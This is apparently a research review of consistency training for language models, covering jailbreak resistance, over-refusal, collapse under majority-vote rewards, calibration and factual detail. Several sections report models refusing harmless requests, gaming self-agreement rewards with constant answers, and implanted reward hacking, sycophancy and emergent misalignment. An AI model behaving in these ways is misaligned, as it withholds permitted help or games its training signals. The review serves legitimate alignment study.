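BCT trains on responses recorded before training begins. In on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the model instead writes a new response to the wrapped prompt at every step. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, keep a frozen copy of the original model, show it the clean prompt, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same response. For each piece of the response, the penalty is

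$$\delta_t = \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x_{\text{wrapped}}) - \ln \pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x_{\text{clean}})$$

where π_θ is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. If the new response complies with a harmful request that the copy would have refused, the penalty is large, and the model learns to respond differently.

OPCT and BCT worked about equally well against a fixed set of jailbreaks when trained on 100 harmful requests. The three models complied with 32% to 38% of harmful test requests before training, 0% to 4% after BCT and 0% to 1% after OPCT. Han and colleagues report that BCT caused much more over-refusal than OPCT on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but they give no rate. Their appendix reports how much general abilities fell, as measured by GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), MATH-500 (mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions).

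| Model | Test | Before | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA-Diamond | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| | MATH-500 | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |
| | IFEval | 74.1% | 10.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| | MATH-500 | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| | IFEval | 84.1% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA-Diamond | 40.9% | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| | MATH-500 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
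| | IFEval | 84.3% | 45.3% | 68.4% |

GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 3.5% suggests that gpt-oss-20b usually failed to give a valid answer. The scores don't show whether it refused or its output broke down in some other way.

The training settings may explain some of the damage. Han and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b with BCT for nine passes over the 100 examples, while Irpan and colleagues made one pass over a much larger set. Repeating the same refusals nine times could easily teach a model to refuse too much. The learning rate for BCT was also ten times the rate for OPCT.

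But refusals can't fully explain the losses in general ability. When the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b to reduce sycophancy, using recorded answers to multiple-choice questions, it still lost 15 to 35 points on the three tests of general ability. With OPCT, the losses were about 7 points or less.

A loss of decisiveness would have been hard to see in the sycophancy tests. If Han and colleagues could not find an answer letter in a response from gpt-oss-20b, they left that question out of the accuracy calculation. For the other two models, they took the answer letter with the highest probability, so those models could not decline to answer. The probabilities would also have shown how firm each choice was, but the results include only the chosen letters.

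### A small rise in refusals under OPCT

OPCT also led to some over-refusal in a different task, which trained models to mention safety hazards. The frozen copy was given a relevant safety fact, such as the need for ventilation when handling dry ice, and the model in training was trained to respond as if it had been given the fact too. The copy was instructed not to refuse, but in one example from Han and colleagues, it still declined to advise on using dry ice in an unventilated room.

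Safe-SAGE-Eval measures over-refusal using harmless questions on similar topics. A response fails only if it is a one-sentence refusal. After OPCT, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81, and ordinary fine-tuning on recorded responses did no better. The other two models scored at least as well after OPCT as before.

A few refusals can noticeably lower the safety score, so the drop does not mean that Llama refused 8% more questions. For each safety fact, the researchers calculate the share of questions that the model passes, and the score is the fraction of nine thresholds that this share meets. Five of the thresholds are 92% or higher. A model that refuses 3% of the questions about a fact meets only six of the nine and scores 0.67 on that fact. The researchers attribute the drop to over-refusal on a few facts.

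### When training suppresses harmless behaviour

Some training suppresses harmless behaviour without producing refusals. Gautam and colleagues compared BCT and ACT with two new methods that act on other parts of the model. Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches how much weight the model gives to each earlier piece of text. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches activity inside the blocks that process each piece of text separately.

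In one test, biographical facts in the prompt led a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer as if it were the person described. The researchers used facts about Hitler to train the model to ignore such context, then tested it on 24 harmful figures and 20 harmless ones, such as Marie Curie. An alignment score from 0 to 100 rates the model's answers to moral questions, and higher is better.

| Training | Adopts a harmful identity | Adopts a harmless identity | Alignment score, harmless figures |
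|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| MLPCT | 0% | 0% | 60 |
| AttCT | 49% | 52% | 98 |
| ACT | 39% | 49% | 96 |

BCT and MLPCT stopped the model from taking on any identity, harmless or not. BCT gave the same result when the training facts were about Gandhi instead of Hitler, so the model had learned to ignore biographical context in general. This is not clearly a fault in BCT, since the facts did not include a request to play a role, and the model's moral answers remained good. MLPCT did more damage. Its alignment score was 60 for each of the 20 harmless figures, which suggests that its answers hardly depended on the person described. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the model lost the ability to engage constructively with biographical context.

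Other results from the same study suggest that BCT can make a model answer more often. Gemma-3-27B failed to give a readable answer to 26 of 200 multiple-choice questions when it had to answer without reasoning first. After BCT that taught it to stay calm when users kept rejecting its answers, that number fell to 8. Ordinary instruction training instead lowered it to 3, so the model may simply have learned the answer format.

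Training on jailbreak data did not always increase refusals of harmful requests either. Qwen3-4B complied with 6% of ClearHarm requests before training and 27% after AttCT. Unlike BCT, AttCT does not train on the text of a refusal, so it does not directly teach the model to refuse.

### Rate matching

Gupta and colleagues tested BCT, ACT, AttCT and rate matching on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Rate matching is a form of reinforcement learning that compares how often the model gives the suggested answer with and without the cue. The researchers sample 128 answers to each version of a question and reward each answer to the cued version by

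$$r = -(\hat{p} - p_{\text{ref}})(y - \hat{p})$$

Here p̂ is the rate at which the model gives the suggested answer with the cue, p_ref is the rate without it, and y is 1 if the answer is the suggested one and 0 otherwise. If the model gives the suggested answer 70% of the time with the cue and 40% without it, that answer gets a reward of −0.09 and any other answer gets +0.21. Training therefore makes the suggested answer less common until the two rates match.

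The rates also match if the model gives the same letter every time. Gupta and colleagues tried seven learning rates on Gemma, and at five of them the model gave the same letter, or no readable letter, on at least 95% of questions without a cue. An anchor reward, which keeps the rates without a cue close to their original values, prevented this at one of those learning rates but not at two higher ones. The researchers excluded the collapsed runs from their comparison.

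### Correct suggestions lose their influence too

All four methods made the models less likely to follow a misleading suggestion of the kind used in training. To test whether the models could still benefit from correct suggestions, Gupta and colleagues took questions the models got wrong without help and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one.

Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion, correct and wrong, on more than half of these questions. Training reduced the influence of both by about the same amount. The drop for correct suggestions minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points across the methods.

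Helpful suggestions changed the trained models' answers less often, but the models still chose an answer rather than hedging. If they had started hedging, their accuracy on questions without suggestions should have fallen sharply. On the main test set it fell by at most 5 points, and for Llama it rose by 4 points after rate matching. Gemma's accuracy on a separate test fell further after BCT, from about 60% to 51%, but lower accuracy alone does not show that a model is hedging.

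Ignoring suggestions can still leave a model less certain than it should be. Suppose a model has no idea which of four options is right, and users who suggest an answer are right 80% of the time. The model should give the suggested option a probability of 80%. If it ignores the suggestion, it gives each option 25%. It is uncertain because it discarded useful information, even though the training did not reward uncertainty.

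In the training data, though, ignoring suggestions was the right policy. Only 239 of the 1,213 suggestions (about 20%) were correct, compared with the 25% expected from choosing randomly among four options. Even when a suggestion was correct, BCT often trained the model to reject it, because the target was the model's own answer without the cue. For Gemma, that answer differed from the correct suggestion in 144 of the 239 cases.

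Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by changing BCT's targets. One version adjusted the model's original probabilities as if suggestions were right 80% of the time, as in the calculation above. Another used the true answers to correct the target when it was wrong and the suggestion was right. They had decided in advance to call a method selective if correct suggestions lost at most half as much influence as wrong ones. On Gemma, this ratio was 1.26 for ordinary BCT, 1.45 for the adjusted probabilities and 1.06 for the true answers. Both changes mostly weakened the training's effect on all suggestions.

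Resistance to suggestions may also come partly from something other than learning consistency. As a control, the researchers trained the models on the same answers without suggestions in the prompts. On Gemma, this reduced how often the model followed misleading suggestions of the trained kind by two thirds as much as BCT did. One possible reason is that training a model on its own outputs can make its answers vary less, and Huang and Zhang found that opposing opinions changed a model's answer less often when its samples had all agreed. But on Llama, the same control made the model follow suggestions more.

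## Does rewarding agreement among a model's own answers make it more certain?

Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer pushes it towards certainty, whether or not that answer is right. In experiments, accuracy often rises at first, but some long training runs end with a model that gives the same answer to every question. Researchers have measured accuracy far more often than certainty, and one can rise without the other.

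### From a vote to a reward

An influential version is test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*. The model answers the same question 64 times. A program extracts the final answer from each reply and uses the most common one as the label. Replies with that answer get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. Reinforcement learning on half of the replies then makes the rewarded ones more likely. The method doesn't need correct answers, so the model can train on the test questions.

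Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and A wins the vote. The average reward is 0.6. Replies with A score 0.4 above that average and replies with B score 0.6 below it, so training makes A more common.

| Share of A | Expected reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.97 bits |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.88 bits |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.47 bits |
| 100% | 1 | 0 bits |

The reward keeps rising until the model always answers A, whether A or B is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1. Once all the replies agree, they all get the same reward, so the question provides no further training signal.

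A vote can also go to B by chance. With five replies, A wins about 68% of the time, and with 64 replies, about 95%. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this sampling error from cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong. More samples reduce the sampling error, but detecting that the most likely answer is wrong generally requires outside supervision.

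### Better accuracy, worse calibration

Suppose the 60/40 split is well calibrated, so that over many such questions A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. A randomly sampled answer is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). After training, the model always answers A and is right 60% of the time, so a study that reports only accuracy would show an improvement. But the model's Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40, because it is now certain of answers that are wrong 40% of the time.

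Zuo and colleagues report large gains in accuracy on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) and MATH-500, and smaller or no gains on science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
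| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Greater certainty can't explain all of this improvement. A model that only learned to repeat its original majority answers would be as accurate as the original vote. In one run with the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, single answers became over 20 percentage points more accurate than that vote. But some of the gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers in a readable format. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, so the difficulty of the problems probably wasn't what limited its score.

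When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Most rewards were correct because the model's wrong answers were scattered, with the most common answer making up only 16.6% of replies. Suppose the right answer is 5 and ten replies contain three 2s, one 5 and six other numbers. The most common answer is 2, so training wrongly rewards the three 2s and wrongly gives the 5 nothing, but the other six replies correctly get nothing. This protection weakens as the model becomes more certain. If 90% of replies give the same wrong answer, at least 90% of the rewards are wrong.

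Zuo and colleagues plot entropy during training but give no figures, noting only that it stayed high in two failed runs. They don't measure calibration. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked certainty more directly, using the share of replies that gave the majority answer. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on AIME 2024, this share rose much faster with majority-vote labels than with true labels, without a matching gain in accuracy.

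### When agreement turns into collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar method for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 competition problems, with 32 replies to each. At first, accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as it did with true labels. Accuracy peaked at roughly double the untrained model's after 400 to 600 training steps, then fell sharply. Training with true labels kept improving the model.

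The fall in accuracy coincided with a sudden jump in the reward. The model had learned to write an essentially random string of text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. On an easier set of 12,000 problems, accuracy also collapsed, but only after more than two passes through the data. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of labelled problems to find when accuracy peaks.

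In this collapse, the final answers had become constant while the text before them had very high entropy. The vote counts only final answers, so the reward doesn't constrain the rest of the reply. Entropy averaged over the whole reply could therefore rise just as the model stopped varying its answers.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B, which was trained on science problems and rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers. On a problem about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. The model could still solve these problems, but both replies got full reward for answering 0 because all the other replies gave the same answer.

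A model would earn the same vote reward by giving a different firm answer to each question, but answering 0 every time requires no problem-solving.

Several later methods try to keep a wrong majority from growing. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with tools, so a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a label only when agreement is strong. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another method that intervenes when correct answers disappear from the votes, but cautions that such rewards still depend on the model's own answers.

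Votes can also supply preferences instead of rewards. Self-consistency preference optimization, a 2024 method, trains a model to prefer its more consistent answers to its less consistent ones. Wang and colleagues also use votes this way, with DPO, and make more cautious updates when a vote looks unreliable. Their method was at least as accurate as the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

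### Rewards for confidence

Other methods reward low entropy or high confidence instead of using a vote among the model's answers. These objectives directly reward decisiveness, since a model that gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time lowers its entropy by giving A more often.

Zou, Yao and Khalil (2025), in *Thinking, Faithful and Stable*, combined a penalty for sudden rises in entropy with a reward for stated confidence. The confidence reward uses the correct answers, so this is not consistency training, but the study measured both entropy and calibration. Its confidence reward is

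$$R = (2 \cdot \text{correct} - 1)(2 \cdot \text{confidence} - 1)$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.2 × (2 × confidence − 1), which is highest at 100% confidence. The formula therefore favours full confidence in any answer that is more likely right than wrong, and zero confidence in the rest.

After training Qwen3-0.6B, average entropy fell from 0.431 to 0.405, and expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of answers) fell from 0.42 to 0.19. These results are weak because the test had only 100 questions, and the model answered only three more correctly after training. The starting calibration error of 0.42 also can't come from the same answers as the reported average gap of 0.38 between confidence and correctness on individual answers, because grouping answers can't widen that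 gap.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model according to how an evaluator answered questions about its solutions. When the model acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose and then dropped sharply while the reward kept climbing. Its solutions became full of assertions such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

### Models with implanted faults

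Africa and Mani studied whether consistency training makes bad behaviour more or less common. They fine-tuned open models to create 108 versions, each with one of four faults:

- reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored
- emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, here on risky financial advice, leads to broadly harmful behaviour
- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem
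- a spurious correlation, here rating restaurant reviews as positive because they mention ambiance.

They then applied BCT, ACT and five methods that generated new training answers, for example by keeping the most probable of three answers or by having the model revise a draft. None of the seven used a majority vote. As a control, they also trained models on their own single most likely answer, with no selection or revision.

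The table gives the average change in how often each fault appeared, in percentage points. The BCT, ACT and control figures and the averages for the five generating methods all come from models with up to 20 billion parameters.

| Fault | Rate before | Runs in which it fell | Five generating methods | Control | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 63% | −9.1 | −7.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
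| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 72% | −1.8 | −0.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 50% | −0.3 | +1.2 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 25% | +4.2 | −0.7 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The control reduced reward hacking almost as much as the five methods did on average. In another test, selecting from up to 16 answers generally worked no better than using one. Africa and Mani conclude that fine-tuning on self-generated answers explains much of the methods' effect on reward hacking and emergent misalignment. Most of the selecting and revising methods also increased sycophancy, but the control did not, so this fine-tuning doesn't explain that increase.

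These results can't come simply from strengthening whatever a model does most often. Reward hacking and sycophancy started at almost the same rate, yet reward hacking fell and sycophancy rose. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophantic answers follow one template of validation and praise, while reward hacks vary a lot. Most replies could then be hacks without any one hack being common. Their evidence is indirect. They compared training answers from a small and a large Llama model, and the two models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

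The pattern also depended on the model. In 70-billion-parameter models, the generating methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but barely changed in the version already trained to follow instructions.

Africa and Mani did not measure entropy. In the test for emergent misalignment, a refusal counted as a good answer, so a model could have improved by refusing more. But refusals made up only 1.2% of about 509,000 replies that they scored in a check on this test. On a separate set of harmful requests, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, which also counts against a general rise in refusals. (One appendix treats this rise as safer behaviour, but the main text treats higher scores as more harmful.)

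The large improvements under BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models, since a model that rarely gives a usable answer has fewer chances to exploit a loophole. After BCT, accuracy averaged 25.7% on MMLU, about the level of guessing, and 1.5% on GPQA, far below it. The five generating methods left MMLU accuracy at around 52%.

### Two levels of confidence

A model can also be trained to state its confidence in words based on how much its sampled answers agree. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. This requires an answer key, so the method does not rely purely on self-consistency.

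The planned experiment failed. It used only questions on which the most common answer was correct, so nearly all the targets were high, and the trained model still gave near-maximum confidence almost every time. After an exploratory second run that used all 2,000 questions, the model gave its confidence as 5% on 494 of 1,000 new questions and 95% on 498.

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Share correct |
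|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of questions. After training, its stated confidence was about as decisive, meaning as far from 50%, but more informative, because it now helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. It was still too extreme, and stating 22% and 77% instead would have improved the Brier score from about 0.21 to 0.175. Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

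The lack of mid-range answers probably comes from the training data. In 84.6% of cases, the original model's ten answers were either all correct or all wrong, so few questions had intermediate targets. The test also recorded only the model's most likely reply. A model that was about equally likely to write "5%" or "95%" would therefore be recorded as giving one of them rather than their average.

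### Widening the gap between the top two tokens

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) deliberately made models more certain. Even a model that always picks its most likely token (a word or piece of a word) can give different replies to the same prompt. The number of prompts a computer processes together changes how it rounds its calculations, and these tiny differences can swap the top two tokens when they are nearly tied.

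To make near-ties rarer, the researchers added a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\max\big(0,\; m - (\ell_1 - \ell_2)\big)$$

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the model's scores for its top two tokens, and ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ equals the gap between the tokens' log-probabilities. The penalty applies only when this gap is smaller than m. In the main experiment, m was 1.5, so the penalty stopped once the top token was about 4.5 times as probable as the runner-up. The tests used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

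| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Token changes | 197 | 128 |
| Replies that changed | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Accuracy | 35.9% | 33.1% |
| Gap, 5th percentile | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Gap, median | 6.25 | 6.0 |
| Gap, 95th percentile | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The model became more decisive where it had been closest to a tie. Elsewhere it became slightly less decisive, because the penalty does not preserve gaps that are already large. The benefit did not carry over to programming problems.

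An earlier version of the penalty had the opposite effect. It widened the gap between the correct token and its strongest rival, often by promoting a token the model had ranked low. This created new near-ties and cut the median gap from 1.125 to 0.625.

### Picked answers and averaged answers

Majority voting pushes a model towards certainty because it picks one answer as the target. A method that averaged the model's probabilities could make it less certain. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.3 under another. Averaging could move both to 0.6, while majority voting could pick "yes", the more common answer overall, and move both towards 1.

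| Target | Probabilities of "yes" | Mean distance from one half | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.68 bits |
| Average | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.97 bits |
| Picked answer | 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

The entropy of an average of probability distributions is never lower than the average of their entropies, so a model that exactly matches its average answer distribution across prompts can't end up with lower entropy overall. Averaging raises entropy only when the model's probabilities differ between prompts. It has no effect on repeated samples of a single prompt, because a model that imitates all its samples keeps the same probabilities.

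Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analysed training that rewards agreement while also pulling the answers towards equal probabilities. Their simplified setting has one question with n possible answers. Each answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and c is the strength of the pull towards equal probabilities. If c is below 1/n, the answer that was most common at the start comes to dominate from almost every starting point. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), all answers end up equally probable. Between these values, the result depends on the starting point.

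With ten possible answers, the two boundaries are 0.1 and about 0.28. At c = 0.05, the leading answer settles at about 95%. Majority voting is harder to counteract. In a comparison using groups of 16 samples, its boundaries were three to four times as high as those of the agreement reward.

They also tried a bonus for rare answers while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 with majority votes. The bonus prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right, but single answers were less accurate than without it.

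Their analysis shows that a method can sharpen a model's answers without picking one. If 60% of the answers are A and 40% are B, the agreement reward gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, but the model still gets the most reward by always answering A. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that majority votes discard information about how the answers were distributed. Including that information in the reward would not be enough to keep answers spread out, because reinforcement learning maximises reward rather than matching a distribution.

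Two other results limit the explanation. The penalty on MedGemma made the model's answers to two wordings more similar without picking an answer, and the model still collapsed to "Yes". The failed margin penalty picked a token, but it narrowed the gap between the two most likely tokens because its pick was often not the most likely one. Picking a token reliably makes the model more certain only when that token is already the most likely.

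The training target also differs between versions of BCT. Irpan and colleagues, who suspected that BCT lowers entropy, trained on one recorded response to each prompt. Africa and Mani instead trained the model to match the original model's full probabilities for each token, which should preserve its uncertainty.

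## Do written answers become vaguer, shorter or more often withheld?

A model can make its free-text answers more consistent by saying less. "The bridge opened in the 1930s" is harder to contradict than "The bridge opened in 1932", and "I don't know" doesn't contradict any other answer. When researchers counted the facts in answers before and after training, the number of correct facts fell in some models and rose in others. The result depended heavily on whether the training rewarded additional facts.

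### Scoring agreement between texts

Unlike yes/no answers, two paragraphs can partly agree, so researchers have several ways to measure how consistent they are. The simplest scores, such as BLEU and Rouge-L, count shared words and phrases. Embedding methods such as BERTScore turn each text into lists of numbers and compare those. Entailment models classify whether one text follows from another. Researchers can also ask a second language model whether two texts convey the same information.

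These scores differ in how well they match human judgement. In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025), Raj, Gupta and colleagues asked three volunteers to label pairs of answers as consistent or not. The correlation with their labels was 0.73 for an entailment model but only 0.26 for Rouge-L. BERTScore was high for every language model tested and barely differed between them.

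One answer can entail another without being entailed by it. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) use the example of whom Simple Simon met on his way to the fair. "A pie-man" follows from "a pie-man, a horse, a cow, and a fox", but not the other way round. A score that checks only one direction can favour vague answers, because they follow from many different specific ones. Tjandra and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent only if each follows from the other. This test separates a vague answer from a specific one, but two equally vague answers still count as equivalent.

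Longer answers also have more details that can differ. If a model repeats each detail of an answer 80% of the time, independently of the others, two answers with five details each will match on all five only 33% of the time. The model could raise its consistency score by giving only one of those details, without repeating it any more reliably.

### Counting correct and incorrect facts

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models to write biographies and answer medical questions. They measured informativeness directly by counting the correct and incorrect facts in each answer. One version of their method, FactTune-MC, relies on the model's agreement with itself instead of known correct answers.

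GPT-3.5 lists the separate claims in each answer and turns each one into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A Llama model then answers that question 20 times. The claim's score is the share of samples that give the most common reply, and the answer's score is the average of its claims' scores. DPO then trains the model to prefer higher-scoring answers to lower-scoring ones.

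The score is an average, so leaving out uncertain claims raises it. For example, an answer with five claims that each score 0.9 and five that each score 0.5 scores 0.7 overall. If each score matches the claim's chance of being right, the answer contains seven correct claims on average. Leaving out the five uncertain claims raises the score to 0.9 but reduces the average number of correct claims to 4.5.

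The table shows the average number of facts per answer before and after this training. The medical counts of correct facts include only facts relevant to the question.

| Model | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect | Medical, correct | Medical, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | 13.8 → 10.6 | 12.2 → 2.9 | 10.8 → 12.3 | 6.3 → 6.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 | 11.8 → 11.4 | 6.8 → 4.8 |
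| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 19.0 → 20.9 | 6.4 → 4.8 | 9.6 → 10.3 | 5.5 → 5.7 |

After training, Llama-1's biographies contained about half as many claims. Most of the lost claims were false, but each biography also lost about three correct facts. Llama-2's biographies lost about one correct fact each. The chat model, which had already been trained on human preferences, included more correct facts in both its biographies and its answers about medical conditions. The tests covered only 59 people and 50 medical conditions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

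A second version also averaged the scores of individual claims, but checked each claim against Wikipedia instead. Correct facts per biography rose from 13.8 to 14.8 for Llama-1 and from 12.2 to 17.1 for Llama-2. So averaging lets a model score well by saying less, but doesn't force it to. One likely reason for the difference between the two versions is that checking against Wikipedia gives full credit for a true fact even if the model is unsure of it, whereas self-agreement gives little.

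### One method, opposite effects

Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) used self-agreement differently in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, and again counted claims. Their method samples 30 answers to a question, splits them into sentences and groups sentences with similar embeddings. An answer gets +1 for each sentence that has a match in its group and −1 for each sentence that stands alone. DPO then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

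The table's last column is the product of the first two, so it is approximate. LongFact is a set of questions that call for long factual answers.

| Model and test | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 121 → 144 | 79.8% → 82.1% | 97 → 118 |
| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 61 → 68 | 55.9% → 58.0% | 34 → 39 |
| Phi-3-mini, LongFact | 90 → 71 | 78.0% → 84.6% | 70 → 60 |
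| Phi-3-mini, biographies | 88 → 67 | 41.7% → 51.8% | 37 → 35 |

The same training made Llama-3 say more and Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, say less. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how consistent the models were before training. Phi-3 produced three groups of unmatched sentences for every matched group, compared with 1.8 for Llama-3. Its biographies averaged −5.6 points before training, so a typical extra sentence lowered its score. Phi-3's preferred answers therefore tended to be short, while Llama-3's tended to be long.

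Requiring more agreement shortened the answers further. When a sentence had to appear in a group of at least three, Phi-3's biographies shrank from 67 claims to 49, and the share of correct claims fell slightly, from 51.8% to 50.4%. Training Phi-3 simply to prefer the shortest answer did not improve accuracy either. It left about 11 claims per biography, and 42.8% of them were correct.

### What an extra claim earns

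Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tested several rewards on Qwen2.5-14B. One rewarded the model for claims that it judged to be true. Another used a separate truthfulness model, trained on claims that the researchers had checked against Wikipedia. Their own method combined the truthfulness model with a checklist of verified facts from the original model's earlier samples, and gave credit for each checklist fact in the answer.

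Precision is the share of claims that outside sources support. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target (64 for LongFact and 32 for LongWiki, a similar test), capped at 1.

| Reward | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.614 | 0.685 | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| Model's own verdicts | 0.232 | 0.718 | 0.498 | 0.567 |
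| Truthfulness model only | 0.633 | 0.793 | 0.369 | 0.724 |
| Truthfulness model and checklist | 0.776 | 0.704 | 0.681 | 0.552 |

Rewarding the model's own verdicts cut recall on LongFact by more than half. The average number of supported facts per answer fell from about 39 to about 15 (counting at most 64 per answer), while precision rose by only three points. But Intuitor, which rewards a model's own confidence, left LongFact recall almost unchanged (0.403 before, 0.397 after). That run started from a different version of the model, which already gave shorter answers.

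The truthfulness model's recall also fell sharply on LongWiki, although its training used outside evidence. Any reward for precision, not only one for consistency, can therefore reduce detail. Adding the checklist raised recall above its starting level on both tests but lowered precision somewhat.

A reward can also push a model to say too much. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives 1 point for each correct claim and subtracts a small penalty ε for every claim, right or wrong. Without that penalty, the model could raise its reward by adding many doubtful claims.

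These designs differ in when it pays to add a claim:

| Score for an answer | An extra claim raises the score if |
|---|---|
| Average agreement per claim (Tian and colleagues) | it gets more agreement than the average of the other claims |
| +1 if matched, −1 if not (Chen and colleagues) | it is more than 50% likely to have a match |
| +1 if correct, minus ε per claim (*Think Through Uncertainty*) | its chance of being correct is greater than ε |
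| Share of a checklist covered (part of the method of Li, Wang and colleagues) | it is on the checklist |

The first score is highest for an answer that contains only the claim the model is most confident in. But DPO limits how far a model moves from its starting point, which may be why Tian and colleagues' models still wrote full paragraphs.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Some researchers use disagreement between samples to teach a model when to withhold an answer. Withholding is the purpose of this training, not a side effect. Tjandra and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and grouped those with the same meaning. They then calculated the semantic entropy, which measures how evenly the answers spread over the groups:

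$$SE = -\sum_i \frac{|C_i|}{M}\ln\frac{|C_i|}{M}$$

Here |Cᵢ| is the number of answers in group i, and M is the total, ten. If seven answers date a bridge to 1932 and three to 1934, the semantic entropy is 0.61. It is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. The researchers trained the model to reply "I don't know the answer" to questions whose semantic entropy was above a chosen threshold. For the rest, they trained it on its own usual answer.

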